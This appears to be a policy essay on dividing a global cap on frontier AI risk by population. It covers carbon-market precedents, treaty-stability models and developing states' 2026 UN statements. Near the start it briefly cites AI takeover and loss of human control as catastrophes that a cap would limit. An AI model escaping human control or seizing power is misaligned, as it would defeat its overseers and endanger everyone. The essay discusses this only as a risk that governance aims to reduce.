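# Would population-based shares of AI risk win developing countries' support for a global cap?

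## What it would mean to divide a global AI risk cap by population

A global cap on AI risk is a proposed legal limit on the total catastrophic risk that developers of frontier AI may create in a given period. States would agree on the limit and enforce it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies build, mostly in the United States and China. The catastrophes include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. No such cap exists, but deliberately slowing frontier AI, or "pacing" it, has support inside the industry. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

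Any cap above zero would let developers take some risk, and states would have to decide how to share it out. One possible rule divides the permitted risk equally per person. Populous developing countries with little frontier AI would then hold allowances that they could keep or sell to countries whose companies need them. These allowances would be an inducement, something of value that a state receives on condition that it supports or joins an agreement. It is not known whether they would win over the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which diplomats often call the Global South.

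### From a cap to a share

The scheme starts with the total catastrophic risk that states will allow in a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, so the total might be a probability that AI causes a specified disaster.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has sketched a limit of this kind for the United States alone. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government could require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below, for example, a 1% existential risk per month. The 1% comes from an illustration in which full-speed development carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, regulation lowers that to about 40%, and the remaining risk is divided among three companies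 and spread over months. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is an enormous amount of risk. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The limit also applies to each company separately, so the total risk allowed would grow with the number of companies, whereas a global cap would have to fix the total.

These risk estimates are too shaky to trade on. Koessler and colleagues call them "still highly unreliable", and companies would have a strong incentive to press assessors for low ones. An allowance would therefore cover something easier to measure, most likely computing power (compute), which cloud providers already meter and bill by the hour. Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter, but they describe the amount used to train a model as a "very imperfect proxy for risk". A careful developer can use as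 much compute as a reckless one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) also points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under a fixed compute limit.

A weighting could correct for some of this. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026), Christoph proposes a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would examine a developer's safeguards, and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for each unit of compute. A training run of 100 units would need 100 permits with a multiplier of 1 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5.

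Once there is a unit, the division is simple arithmetic. Let *R* be the world total of allowances for the period. A state's share is then

share = *R* × (the state's population ÷ world population)

and the amount it has left to sell is

surplus = share − the risk that its own developers create

with both terms in the same units. Take a cap of 1,000 allowances. A state with 3% of the world's people and no frontier developer receives 30 and can sell all of them. A state with 4% of the world's people, whose developers create 500 units of risk, receives 40 and must buy 460. When developers use up the whole cap, the surpluses and the shortfalls add up to zero, so whatever the frontier powers pay for extra allowances goes to states that have some to spare.

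A state could keep its allowances instead of selling them. If it left them unused, the world would take less risk than the cap permits. A state that hopes to build frontier AI later might prefer to save its allowances, if the rules let it. The rules would also have to settle whether a foreign company's data centre counts against the allowances of the host country or of the company's home country. The scheme also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that AI risk can be added up and divided like tonnes of carbon dioxide.

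### Who receives the allowances in published designs

No government appears to have offered other states per-capita shares of AI risk, and no published plan appears to propose doing so. The closest designs, like the population rule, are modeled on carbon markets, but they give the allowances to different recipients.

In a carbon market, a regulator caps total emissions, distributes permits up to the cap and lets polluters trade them. The European Union launched the largest such market in 2005. Regulators at first issued too many permits and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. The permits go to companies. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) note in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that the EU, China, California and South Korea all distribute permits for free, and describe two common rules for doing so. Under "grandfathering",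 a company receives permits equal to its past emissions multiplied by a factor below one. Under "benchmarking", it receives permits equal to its current output multiplied by a standard for how cleanly a firm should produce, with an adjustment for special cases. Because both rules depend on what a company already does, applying either to frontier AI would give nothing to countries without frontier developers, which are the countries that would gain most from a division by population.

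Under Christoph's own design, developers would hold the permits. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes, cap the compute available for them, and require developers to obtain permits, with random audits and escalating penalties for violations. Poorer countries would hold no permits, but money from permit auctions could pay for audit capacity and evaluation facilities in places that lack them.

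Bornstein and Bedi also give free allowances to companies, specifically those that use more than a set number of computing operations. Their cap covers inference, the running of finished models for customers. It doesn't cover training, because they think a limit there would be unrealistic and would damage research. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model without needing any extra allowances. They aim to lower energy use and give small firms a better chance, and they hardly consider catastrophic risk.

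In their model, a company weighs better performance against cost and chooses an amount of computation equal to (*k* ÷ (*a* + *b*)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), where *a* is the cost of an operation, *b* is the market price of the allowance for it, and *k* describes how fast results improve with more computation. The price *b* counts as a cost even for a company with spare allowances, because every operation uses up an allowance it could have sold. The company's initial allocation isn't in the formula and affects only how much the company buys or sells. If the same held among states, dividing the cap by population rather than some other way would mainly change who pays whom and would have little effect on the pattern of AI development. But the model takes the price as given and describes companies, whereas a government might refuse to sell to a rival at any price.

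The third and most ambitious design is part of "Plan A", a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors. In the scenario, which the AI Futures Project recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's permit scheme, in which countries cap their total production of robots and compute, sell permits to the highest bidder and let the buyers trade them. The state then pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend", but a few owners still hold the machines. Growiec and colleagues conclude that this amounts in economic terms to a tax on capital combined with a basic income.

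The cap in this part of Plan A restrains economic growth and limits risk only indirectly. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the plan's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe it as holding growth to one doubling a year. Each country would regulate its own companies. The agreement would begin with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain, regardless of population. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), all other countries join as observers with hardly any vote and follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of future wealth. The blog's author, who wrote a little of the plan's text, thinks even this is a courtesy, since these countries can't do much with AI.

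According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the US government in the scenario pays out most of the permit fees as a dividend to American adults and sends a smaller sum to adults in other countries, except China, which has its own AI boom. By 2035 the dividend reaches $1 million per person in the US and $10,000 abroad, though Astral Codex Ten puts the American figure for that year at $1.6 million. A commenter on *Job-Less Utopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the foreign payment was set lower only out of concern that readers would not believe a larger one.

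Even a generous payment of this kind would differ from an allowance. Recipients would get cash only as long as the US government chose to send it. Their governments could not withhold permits from the market, bargain over the price or use the permits for a project at home. Plan A's foreign dividend is closer to what Dennis and Manning call benefit sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, and to the global dividend Yelizarova proposes in *The Missing Institution*.

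### What would count as support

A developing state could support a cap by voting for it at the United Nations, ratifying a treaty, or enforcing the rules on its own territory. It may well do one without the others, and an inducement large enough to win its vote may be far too small to persuade it to accept inspections.

A vote for a cap in the UN General Assembly is the easiest kind of support to give, because the resolution would not bind the states that voted for it. Each member has one vote, and members of the Group of 77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, make up a majority, so their backing could carry a resolution over the objections of richer states. Population shares are an odd way to seek those votes, because Tuvalu's vote counts for as much as India's but Tuvalu would receive almost none of the allowances.

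Ratification is the step by which a state accepts a treaty as binding law, often after a vote in its parliament. It commits a government to more than a resolution does, but seldom permanently. Finke examined agreements ranging from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change and found that most specify how a member may leave. For a treaty limiting frontier AI, Finke recommends a notice period of only four months, so that members could react quickly if an outsider began to catch up. With such a clause, a state could ratify, sell a year's allowances and withdraw, unless the treaty spread the income over time or made sellers pay it back.

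Enforcing the cap at home would be the most demanding part. A government would have to refuse to host forbidden projects, track advanced chips and admit foreign inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that might hold off superintelligence for decades, and stages for building up to it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, a draft article on chips, would let members make and possess AI chips only under monitoring. Its inducement is harsher than population shares. States outside the treaty could face a "protective response" if they built up chips, and might lose the right to rent chips or use AI models in member countries. The precedent for inspectors is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke attributes states' willingness to admit its inspectors to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear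 war, which is a different motive from income.

Enforcement matters even in countries that have no frontier AI today. By Finke's figures, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a state without one could host one fairly soon if it obtained the chips. Bornstein and Bedi want free allowances for companies because they expect firms to relocate if they have to pay. Under population shares, frontier developers would depend on bought allowances for most of what they do, so any country outside the cap, or lax in enforcing it, would become more attractive to them.

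Selling allowances adds an incentive to cheat. The state in the example above that sells all 30 of its allowances may no longer host any project that the cap covers. If it secretly lets a foreign company build one anyway, it earns money from both the sale and the project, and the world exceeds the cap. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Finding the rest would depend partly on the police, customs officers and electricity regulators of countries that have no frontier AI companies of their own.

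## The case that population shares would win developing states' support

The argument for population shares comes from climate policy, where Indian environmentalists first made it for carbon dioxide emissions. They held that poorer countries would never accept a global limit that left most of the permitted emissions to rich countries, but would accept one that gave every person an equal share and let countries sell what they did not use. This is both a claim about fairness and a prediction about how governments behave. Economists have tested the prediction in models of climate treaties, with mixed results.

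### Equal shares of the atmosphere

In 1991 Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaigning group in New Delhi, published *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. It responded to figures from the World Resources Institute, an American research group, that placed India, China and Brazil among the countries most responsible for global warming. Agarwal and Narain objected that the figures ignored population. Oceans and forests absorb some of the gases people emit, and the two argued that every person has an equal claim to that capacity. By this measure, India was using less than its share and the United States far more.

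The usual alternative was grandfathering, which allocates permits according to past emissions. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Equity Primer* says flatly that developing countries could not join on those terms. Emissions rise with economic growth as long as economies run on carbon, so a poor country that agreed to a permanently lower limit per person would be "accepting a freeze in global inequality". There was also a domestic obstacle because, according to India Environment Portal's *Sharing the air*, the leaders of democratic developing countries must assure their people that climate policy will protect their future economic and ecological rights. A government can show voters an equal entitlement. Agarwal wrote in *Adressing the challenge of climate change* that negotiators needed a framework in which all nations had "equal confidence".

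Aubrey Meyer, a musician who co-founded the Global Commons Institute in London, turned the principle into a timetable called "contraction and convergence". Governments would first agree on a path of falling global emissions. They would then divide each year's total by a formula that starts from present emissions and ends at equal shares per person:

share of the total = (1 − *w*) × share of current emissions + *w* × share of world population

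The weight *w* rises from 0 to 1 by an agreed date. A country with 17% of the world's people and 5% of its emissions would start with 5% of the permits, hold 11% at the halfway point and end with 17%. Rich countries would have time to adjust, and poor ones would know when to expect equality.

The claim that population shares would bring developing countries into a cap varies in strength. Down To Earth's *What equals effective* calls for a mechanism that "provides incentives to all nations to live within their entitled amounts". YES! Magazine's *Changing the Climate* credits the idea to Agarwal and Narain and connects it to the negotiations over the South's participation. According to its summary, advocates make the stronger claim that "it's only within such a rights-based framework that there's any realistic way ...".

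At the Kyoto climate conference in December 1997, the African Group of states called for contraction and convergence, and India pressed for per-capita entitlements. In 2007 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, backed long-term convergence of emissions per person. No binding climate agreement has adopted per-capita shares, so these endorsements are weak evidence about what the governments would have signed. India and the African states were asking for a rule that favoured them, and nobody had yet asked them to accept inspections or a limit in return.

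The sums at stake could have been large. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, presented its 2015 SkyShares proposal, which also converges to equal entitlements, as a possible breakthrough in stabilising the climate and financing development. In a model described by the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics, developing countries can sell the allowances they do not need, and Ethiopia could increase its GDP by 25%. The United States would also gain from trading, because buying allowances is cheaper than making every cut at home. Its costs in 2025 would be 0.73% of GDP with trading and 2% without.

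The argument changes somewhat when the permits cover AI risk. Every economy emits carbon dioxide, so a carbon entitlement protects things that a poor country already does and expects to do more of, such as generating electricity and making cement. Most countries have no frontier AI to protect, so an allowance would mainly be something to sell, or a claim on an industry they may never have. The moral argument is at least as strong, though. If developers lose control of an AI system, people in Dhaka or Lagos could die along with people in California, and they have had even less say in the decision to take the risk.

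### When a state gains by joining

A government that considers a treaty fair may still prefer to stay outside it. The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Scott Barrett (1994) modelled environmental treaties on the assumption that no higher authority can force a country to join or remain. The test of stability in this literature comes from work on cartels, as Azacis (2025) recounts in *Emissions Taxes Versus Tradeable Permits With Many Countries*. A cartel's members all gain from a high price, but each may gain more by leaving and selling more while the others limit their sales.

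For a treaty, the test is whether

payoff inside + transfer ≥ payoff outside while the others comply

The transfer is positive for a state that receives money and negative for one that pays. A treaty is internally stable if the inequality holds for every member, so that none wants to leave. It is externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

Treaties are fragile because a state outside the treaty benefits from the other states' restraint without restraining itself. A treaty can therefore leave every member better off than if there were no treaty and still lose them one by one. Economists use the term "individual rationality" for the requirement that each state do at least as well as it would with no treaty. Germain and Van Steenberghe describe this as necessary but not sufficient for a stable agreement.

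The early models of climate treaties predicted that only small coalitions would survive, and in one such model the stable coalition has three members. Jakob, Lessmann and Wildgrube (2014) explain why in *The Role of Emissions Trading and Permit Allocation in International Climate Agreements*. The models assumed identical countries whose treaty maximises the members' joint welfare. Each new member then obliges all the others to cut emissions more, since they must also consider its benefit, so staying out becomes more attractive as the treaty grows.

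Transfers become useful when countries differ. Suppose the world has three states. North and East have frontier AI developers. South has none, but developers could move there to escape a cap. If South joins the cap, it gains $10 billion a year from lower risk and spends $3 billion enforcing the rules, for a net gain of $7 billion. If it stays out while the other two comply, it gains only $6 billion from lower risk because the world is less safe, but it earns $5 billion from the developers that move in, for a total of $11 billion. The table adds invented figures for North and East.

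| State | Payoff inside, before transfers ($ billion a year) | Payoff outside while the others comply ($ billion a year) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 22 | 15 | can pay up to 7 |
| East | 22 | 15 | can pay up to 7 |
| South | 7 | 11 | needs at least 4 |

South stays out unless it receives at least $4 billion. North and East can pay up to $14 billion between them before one of them would rather leave. Any transfer from $4 billion to $14 billion, split equally between the two payers, keeps all three states in.

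Allowances can deliver that transfer. Suppose the cap is 100 allowances and developers in North and East use 50 each. Under grandfathering, North and East receive 50 each and South receives none, so no money moves and South stays out. If the allowances are instead divided by population, and South has 60% of the people and the others 20% each, South receives 60 and sells them all, while North and East receive 20 each and buy 30 each. At $100 million per allowance, South earns $6 billion. That raises its payoff inside the agreement to $13 billion, so it joins. North and East each pay $3 billion, keep $19 billion and stay.

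The treaty fails if the price is too low or too high. At $50 million, South earns only $3 billion and stays out. At $300 million, North and East pay $9 billion each, leaving them with $13 billion each, less than they would have outside. With these figures, the treaty holds at prices between about $67 million and $233 million. Such a range exists only because the three states' payoffs total $51 billion inside the treaty and $41 billion outside it. If the total were lower inside than outside, no division of the allowances would keep all three in.

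Payments for allowances would be harder for North and East to end than foreign aid to South. Legislatures usually vote on aid every year, and they often cut it when budgets tighten or a new party takes power. The legislatures of North and East would approve the division of allowances once, when they ratified the treaty. After that, their companies would pay South, because they could not legally develop frontier AI without buying allowances. The companies would surely lobby against this cost, but opponents could end the payments only by changing the treaty or leaving it. South would also have a reason to stay in the treaty, provided that only members could sell allowances.

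### How population shares perform in climate models

Jakob and colleagues analysed this kind of transfer in a model with Northern and Southern countries. Each Northern country gains *b*<sub>N</sub> from every unit by which the world cuts emissions, and each Southern country gains a smaller amount, *b*<sub>S</sub>. The treaty assigns cuts by a fixed rule, and only members may trade permits. Let *m* be what the last unit of a Southern country's assigned cut would cost if it made the whole cut at home. Both groups want to be members if the permit price *p* satisfies

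2*m* − *b*<sub>S</sub> ≤ *p* ≤ *b*<sub>N</sub>

The permit price cannot be higher than what a cut is worth to Northern countries, or they will not pay it. It must also be high enough for Southern countries to cover the extra cost of membership by selling permits. If *b*<sub>N</sub> is 10, *b*<sub>S</sub> is 2 and *m* is 5, any price between 8 and 10 meets both conditions. If the treaty demands more of the South and *m* rises to 7, the minimum price becomes 12, which is more than the North will pay.

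With a suitable division of the cuts, every country in the model joins. More Southern members lower the price of permits, which makes membership more attractive to the North, while more Northern members raise the price, which attracts the South. Jakob and colleagues also favour fixing the rule in advance and letting states accept or refuse the whole package. A population formula fits that advice well, since a state cannot easily claim more people than it has.

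But a treaty that attracts everyone does less than would be best for the world, because each Northern country counts only its own benefit when deciding how much to pay. Jakob and colleagues also warn that the allocations that bring every country in may conflict with equal shares per person. Their model assumes that Southern countries accept real cuts, whereas most developing states have no frontier AI to cut. An AI treaty would have to cover the costs of inspections, enforcement and forgone opportunities, which might be small for some states and very large for a state that hopes to build its own models.

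The most direct test of allocation rules is by Altamirano-Cabrera and Finus (2006), in *Permit trading and stability of international climate agreements*. They divided the world into 12 regions, which can form roughly 4,000 coalitions. Their model combined estimates of how climate change develops over time with a game in which regions decide whether to join a climate agreement. They compared seven ways of allocating emission permits. Two "pragmatic" schemes required every member to reduce emissions by the same percentage, while five "equitable" schemes followed moral criteria common in the literature, such as equal permits per person.

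Permit trading could increase participation and make agreements more successful, but the simulations produced stable coalitions only under pragmatic schemes for allocating permits, not under equitable ones such as equal shares per person. This counts against population shares as a way to hold a treaty together, although it supports the broader idea that tradable permits can attract members.

This evidence is weaker for developing states in particular. A treaty can fail because the recipients want more or because the payers want to leave, and equal shares are more likely to drive away the payers. Jakob and colleagues report that Germain and Van Steenberghe doubt that most equitable rules would benefit the countries that have to carry a large part of the burden. With AI, very few countries would carry it. The United States and China have a little over a fifth of the world's people, so if their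 developers used the whole cap, they would have to buy nearly four-fifths of it from other countries.

Meyer's gradual convergence would soften this problem. If South received 30 allowances instead of 60 in the three-state example, and North and East received 35 each, the treaty would hold at prices between about $133 million and $467 million, including some that would break it under full equality. But states without frontier AI would start with almost nothing, and they might reasonably doubt that the later increases would ever arrive.

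Some poorer countries would lose from a population rule. Jouvet, Michel and Rotillon describe an earlier study of carbon permits in Europe and the former Soviet Union. It found that allocating permits by population, GDP or both was unlikely to bring in most Eastern European and former Soviet countries, because they would have lost more than they gained by joining. Those economies used a lot of carbon per person. The closest equivalent in AI would be a small country that hosts many data centres. If the rules counted those centres against the host's allowances, the country would have to buy permits and would have little reason to support the scheme.

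Results also depend on who chooses the allocation and how many countries take part. *The Case for International Emission Trade* (Carbone, Helm and Rutherford, 2009) models countries that each decide, out of self-interest, how many permits to issue themselves. Trading agreements could still be effective, and small groups that paired developed with developing countries often did better than large ones. For an AI cap, that would suggest starting with the frontier powers and a few populous states rather than the United Nations. A small group, however, would leave more countries free to host developers that wanted to avoid the cap.

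Most of these models measure a country's payoff as the benefits of lower emissions minus the costs, but the payoff changes if governments also care about fairness. *Heterogeneous International Agreements* (2002) finds that countries that prefer a more equal distribution of emissions per person, for example developing ones, join only if they can make smaller cuts than the others. An equal share could then be worth more to a state than the money it brings, and an offer based on past emissions could fail even with a generous payment. This is the best theoretical support for Agarwal and Narain's claim that the principle itself matters, although the paper assumes the preference rather than observing it in real governments.

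### AI benefits as an inducement

Writers on AI governance have made a similar proposal, but they would give states that accept safety rules a share of AI's benefits rather than part of a cap. Dennis and Manning start from the same free-rider problem as the climate economists, in which all states may gain from common standards but each may prefer to ignore them. States with small AI sectors may also stay out of an agreement if they fear it would hold back their own industries. Access to benefits could therefore depend on taking part in safety efforts.

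The benefits could be resources for building AI (such as computing power, data and training for engineers), access to finished models, or money from company profits or taxes. The intended recipients are mainly low- and middle-income countries, though for some purposes Dennis and Manning consider any state not at the frontier. They also think sharing could help slow a race. If a state trusts the promise of shared benefits, it may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking a share of the proceeds than by entering a risky contest it would probably lose.

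Whether states receive technology or money matters because, as Dennis and Manning note, sharing technology could narrow the gap between leading and lagging states and encourage a laggard to join the race after all. Income from allowances would not transfer technology directly, although a government could spend it on chips.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) makes the exchange more explicit. It proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home and prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading to other countries. In return, they would share in the benefits of AI, partly as compensation for the burden of regulation. A state that refused the rules would not qualify for these benefits. The model is "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology alongside safeguards against military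 use.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds three kinds of inducement beyond reducing risk: a joint international laboratory that pools money and talent, the distribution of AI resources and technology to states not at the forefront, and trade. Under a trade plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international body would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both took part, other countries would have a strong reason to seek certification. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that finds treaties more effective when they deal with trade or finance and contain means of enforcement. An allowance market would have both features, but so would a threat to cut off trade, which costs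 the frontier powers much less than buying permits.

In most of these proposals, the frontier states or their companies would decide how much to give and could stop giving it. A company can switch off remote access to a model at any time. Dennis and Manning warn that frontier states might break their promises, which could leave a recipient that had planned around the benefits more dependent and vulnerable than before. A provider might also attach harmful conditions, such as forbidding a country to develop competing models or requiring it to use only the provider's cloud services. Some technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came with intellectual property clauses that made the technology hard for recipients to adapt.

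The treaty would set the size of each population share by formula, so no donor would decide it. A government could still lose its share for breaking the treaty, but not for voting against the United States on an unrelated matter.

A grant also differs morally from an entitlement. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did not contribute directly to them. One of their five arguments draws on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. If they are right, payments to poorer countries are closer to a debt than to charity. They do not settle how to pay that debt, and they mention open publication, free services and public provision rather than tradable permits. They also treat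 a claim to benefit from a technology as separate from a right to a say in how it is governed.

A treaty right would still depend on the frontier powers, which could withdraw or press for a higher cap that would lower the price of each allowance. But a country that cuts foreign aid usually loses little, whereas the United States could not cancel India's or Nigeria's allowances without breaking the agreement that also limits China's developers. As long as the United States and China each wanted the other restrained, other countries would have some reason to trust that the payments would continue.

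## The case that developing states want AI capability and a say in the rules

At the Kyoto climate conference in 1997, India and the African Group asked for equal shares of the atmosphere. Governments had an obvious opportunity to ask for equal shares of AI risk in September 2026, when their leaders met for the 81st session of the UN General Assembly. Delegations mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The developing countries that spoke about AI mostly wanted technology, training, investment and a say in the rules.

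Developing states' requests suggest that population shares would not give them what they want. A government would earn money by selling its allowances, but its country would still depend on foreign models, and other states would still decide how fast those models improve.

### Eight governments on limits

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects passages on AI from governments outside the West and China. Eight of these governments represent developing countries, and the table sorts them by whether they would accept limits on frontier AI and what they ask for. Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a sentence or two from most speeches, so "no position quoted" does not mean that the government rejects limits.

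| State | Limits on frontier AI | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Open to them, if a few countries do not control the pace | Decisions in UN forums open to all, and equitable access to AI |
| South Africa | Supports testing and oversight | An African role in setting the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa |
| Barbados | Supports regulation | A say for every state, payment for damage and a way to cut off a model |
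| India | No position quoted | The right to develop its own models |
| DR Congo | No position quoted | A fund to build AI capacity, and recognition of its minerals |
| Bangladesh | No position quoted | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| Nigeria | Wary of policy based on fear | Partners for its young technologists |
| Argentina | Opposes regulation in advance | Freedom for companies to build |

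Pakistan came closest to endorsing a cap. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke on 23 September at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he said humans must keep control over what kinds of capabilities AI gains and how fast. He also welcomed the recognition that competition is driving "a race that no one can win safely", in the words of The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026).

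But Dar attached a condition: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He warned that if a few states set the pace and restrict the others, existing divides will widen and safety will become a pretext for exclusion. This closely resembles the Indian environmentalists' objection to grandfathering. Population shares would answer part of it, because they would give Pakistan about 3% of the allowances and give the frontier powers fewer than they need. Dar instead wanted the issues settled in UN forums open to every state, because the decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

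Much of the speech also dealt with weapons, including the danger that AI will leave commanders too little time to think. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that Pakistan returned to the Council in November to urge that decisions about nuclear weapons remain under human control. A cap on frontier developers would only partly address these concerns, so Pakistan's support for guardrails may not extend to every kind of limit.

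Nigeria was much less receptive. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's address, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The address, published in full in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. It attributes much of the anxiety about AI to distrust among countries. The knife comparison covers misuse but not the loss of human control, where the danger comes from the system itself. A government that doubts the danger would see little benefit in lowering global risk. In the treaty models, its payoff inside the agreement would therefore be lower, and bringing it in would require a larger transfer.

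Argentina objects on principle. President Javier Milei said that letting governments control innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Argentina would promise not to regulate in advance, limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and offer tax incentives. These are the policies of a country that hopes to host AI companies, and staying outside a cap would help it attract them. Argentina's share of the world's population would entitle it to only five or six of every 1,000 allowances, which is modest compensation for giving up that ambition.

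India made the case for capability most directly. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, asserted "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. India wanted a fair share of a limit at Kyoto, but on AI Jaishankar emphasised freedom to build, and it is unclear whether India would accept any limit. A scheme that pays countries to leave frontier AI to others would fit poorly with this position.

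### Minerals, access and damages

Two African governments linked AI to their countries' minerals. DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide" and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" and called for more ore to be processed in the country where it is mined. In its address, Nigeria similarly called for Africa to move beyond exporting raw materials into manufacturing and technology.

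Allowances are an awkward offer to governments with these aims. A country that sold its allowances abroad would be exporting a raw input that foreign companies turned into a far more valuable product, much as it now exports ore. The income might be welcome, but the sales would create few jobs and wouldn't help train engineers. A treaty could issue new allowances every year at no cost to the seller, whereas a mine can run out or damage the land around it. But some African states can also bargain with their minerals, and may prefer to trade those for factories or data centres.

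Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills development and affordable access to modern technologies. In the same week, Kashifu Inuwa, the director-general of Nigeria's technology agency, said that new technologies must expand what people can do and must not deepen inequality, according to Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026). Nigeria had taken a similar position a year earlier, when it asked the Assembly for help closing the digital divide and said that AI must stand for "Africa Included", according to the United Nations (2025).

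Money would help developing states get affordable access to AI, but technology transfer is harder to buy. It requires a company to share designs, software or expertise, and the company may refuse at any price or its government may forbid the sale. A state with allowance income could pay for subscriptions to foreign models and send students abroad, but it could not count on obtaining the knowledge needed to build a competing model.

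Barbados asked for a say in the rules more explicitly than any of the others. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Assembly that AI will affect every state and therefore needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Population shares would do little for Barbados, which has about 280,000 people and would receive about 0.03 allowances out of a global total of 1,000.

### What the United Nations can decide

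How much say developing states get in the rules depends partly on what UN bodies have the power to do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, one of two AI bodies the General Assembly created in August 2025, consists of 40 experts who assess evidence about AI's risks and benefits. Under its mandate, its reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel could therefore estimate how dangerous a type of AI development is, and governments could use that estimate when negotiating a cap, but the Panel could not set the cap.

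The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other participants. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs publish a non-binding summary of the discussion. The Dialogue appeals to developing states mainly because all of them may attend. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Two civil society coalitions wanted more than attendance, and their *Joint statement* (Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance, 2026) called on the Dialogue to deliver a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights and development.

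Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which Suminwa endorsed in the Assembly. The fund could pay for the computing power, skills and institutions that a country needs to use AI and manage its risks, but it would have no authority over frontier developers.

None of the three could adopt a binding cap. The General Assembly could begin negotiations on a treaty, which would bind only the states that ratified it. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI in September. A cap with population shares would probably have to begin with General Assembly negotiations, and the states that wanted it would still need the frontier powers to join.

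The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member without each one's consent. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the United States and China are among the five permanent members with a veto, so either could block a cap. No African or Latin American country has a permanent seat. In its address, Nigeria demands at least two for Africa, with a veto for as long as the veto exists. Since Nigeria's government cares this much about formal power, it would probably notice that the allowances don't provide any.

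The Group of 77 has a similar but broader grievance. Its foreign ministers adopted a *Ministerial Declaration* (Group of 77, 2026) in New York on 25 September. The *Declaration* states that the inequities behind the group's founding in 1964 persist in trade, finance and technology, and it calls for UN reforms to strengthen the voice and representation of developing countries. These ministers would probably not welcome a cap that a few powers had negotiated outside the UN, even if it gave their countries generous shares.

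The G77 would also find it difficult to take a common position in favour of population shares because it issues its declarations jointly with China, whose developers would probably use more than China's share of a cap. A population rule would then require China to buy allowances from other developing countries. India and China could both benefit from counting carbon emissions per person, because both had large populations and low emissions for their size. Their interests differ on frontier AI, and the group might find it easier to agree on technology transfer, which it could ask mainly Western countries to pay for.

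### The Bridgetown summit

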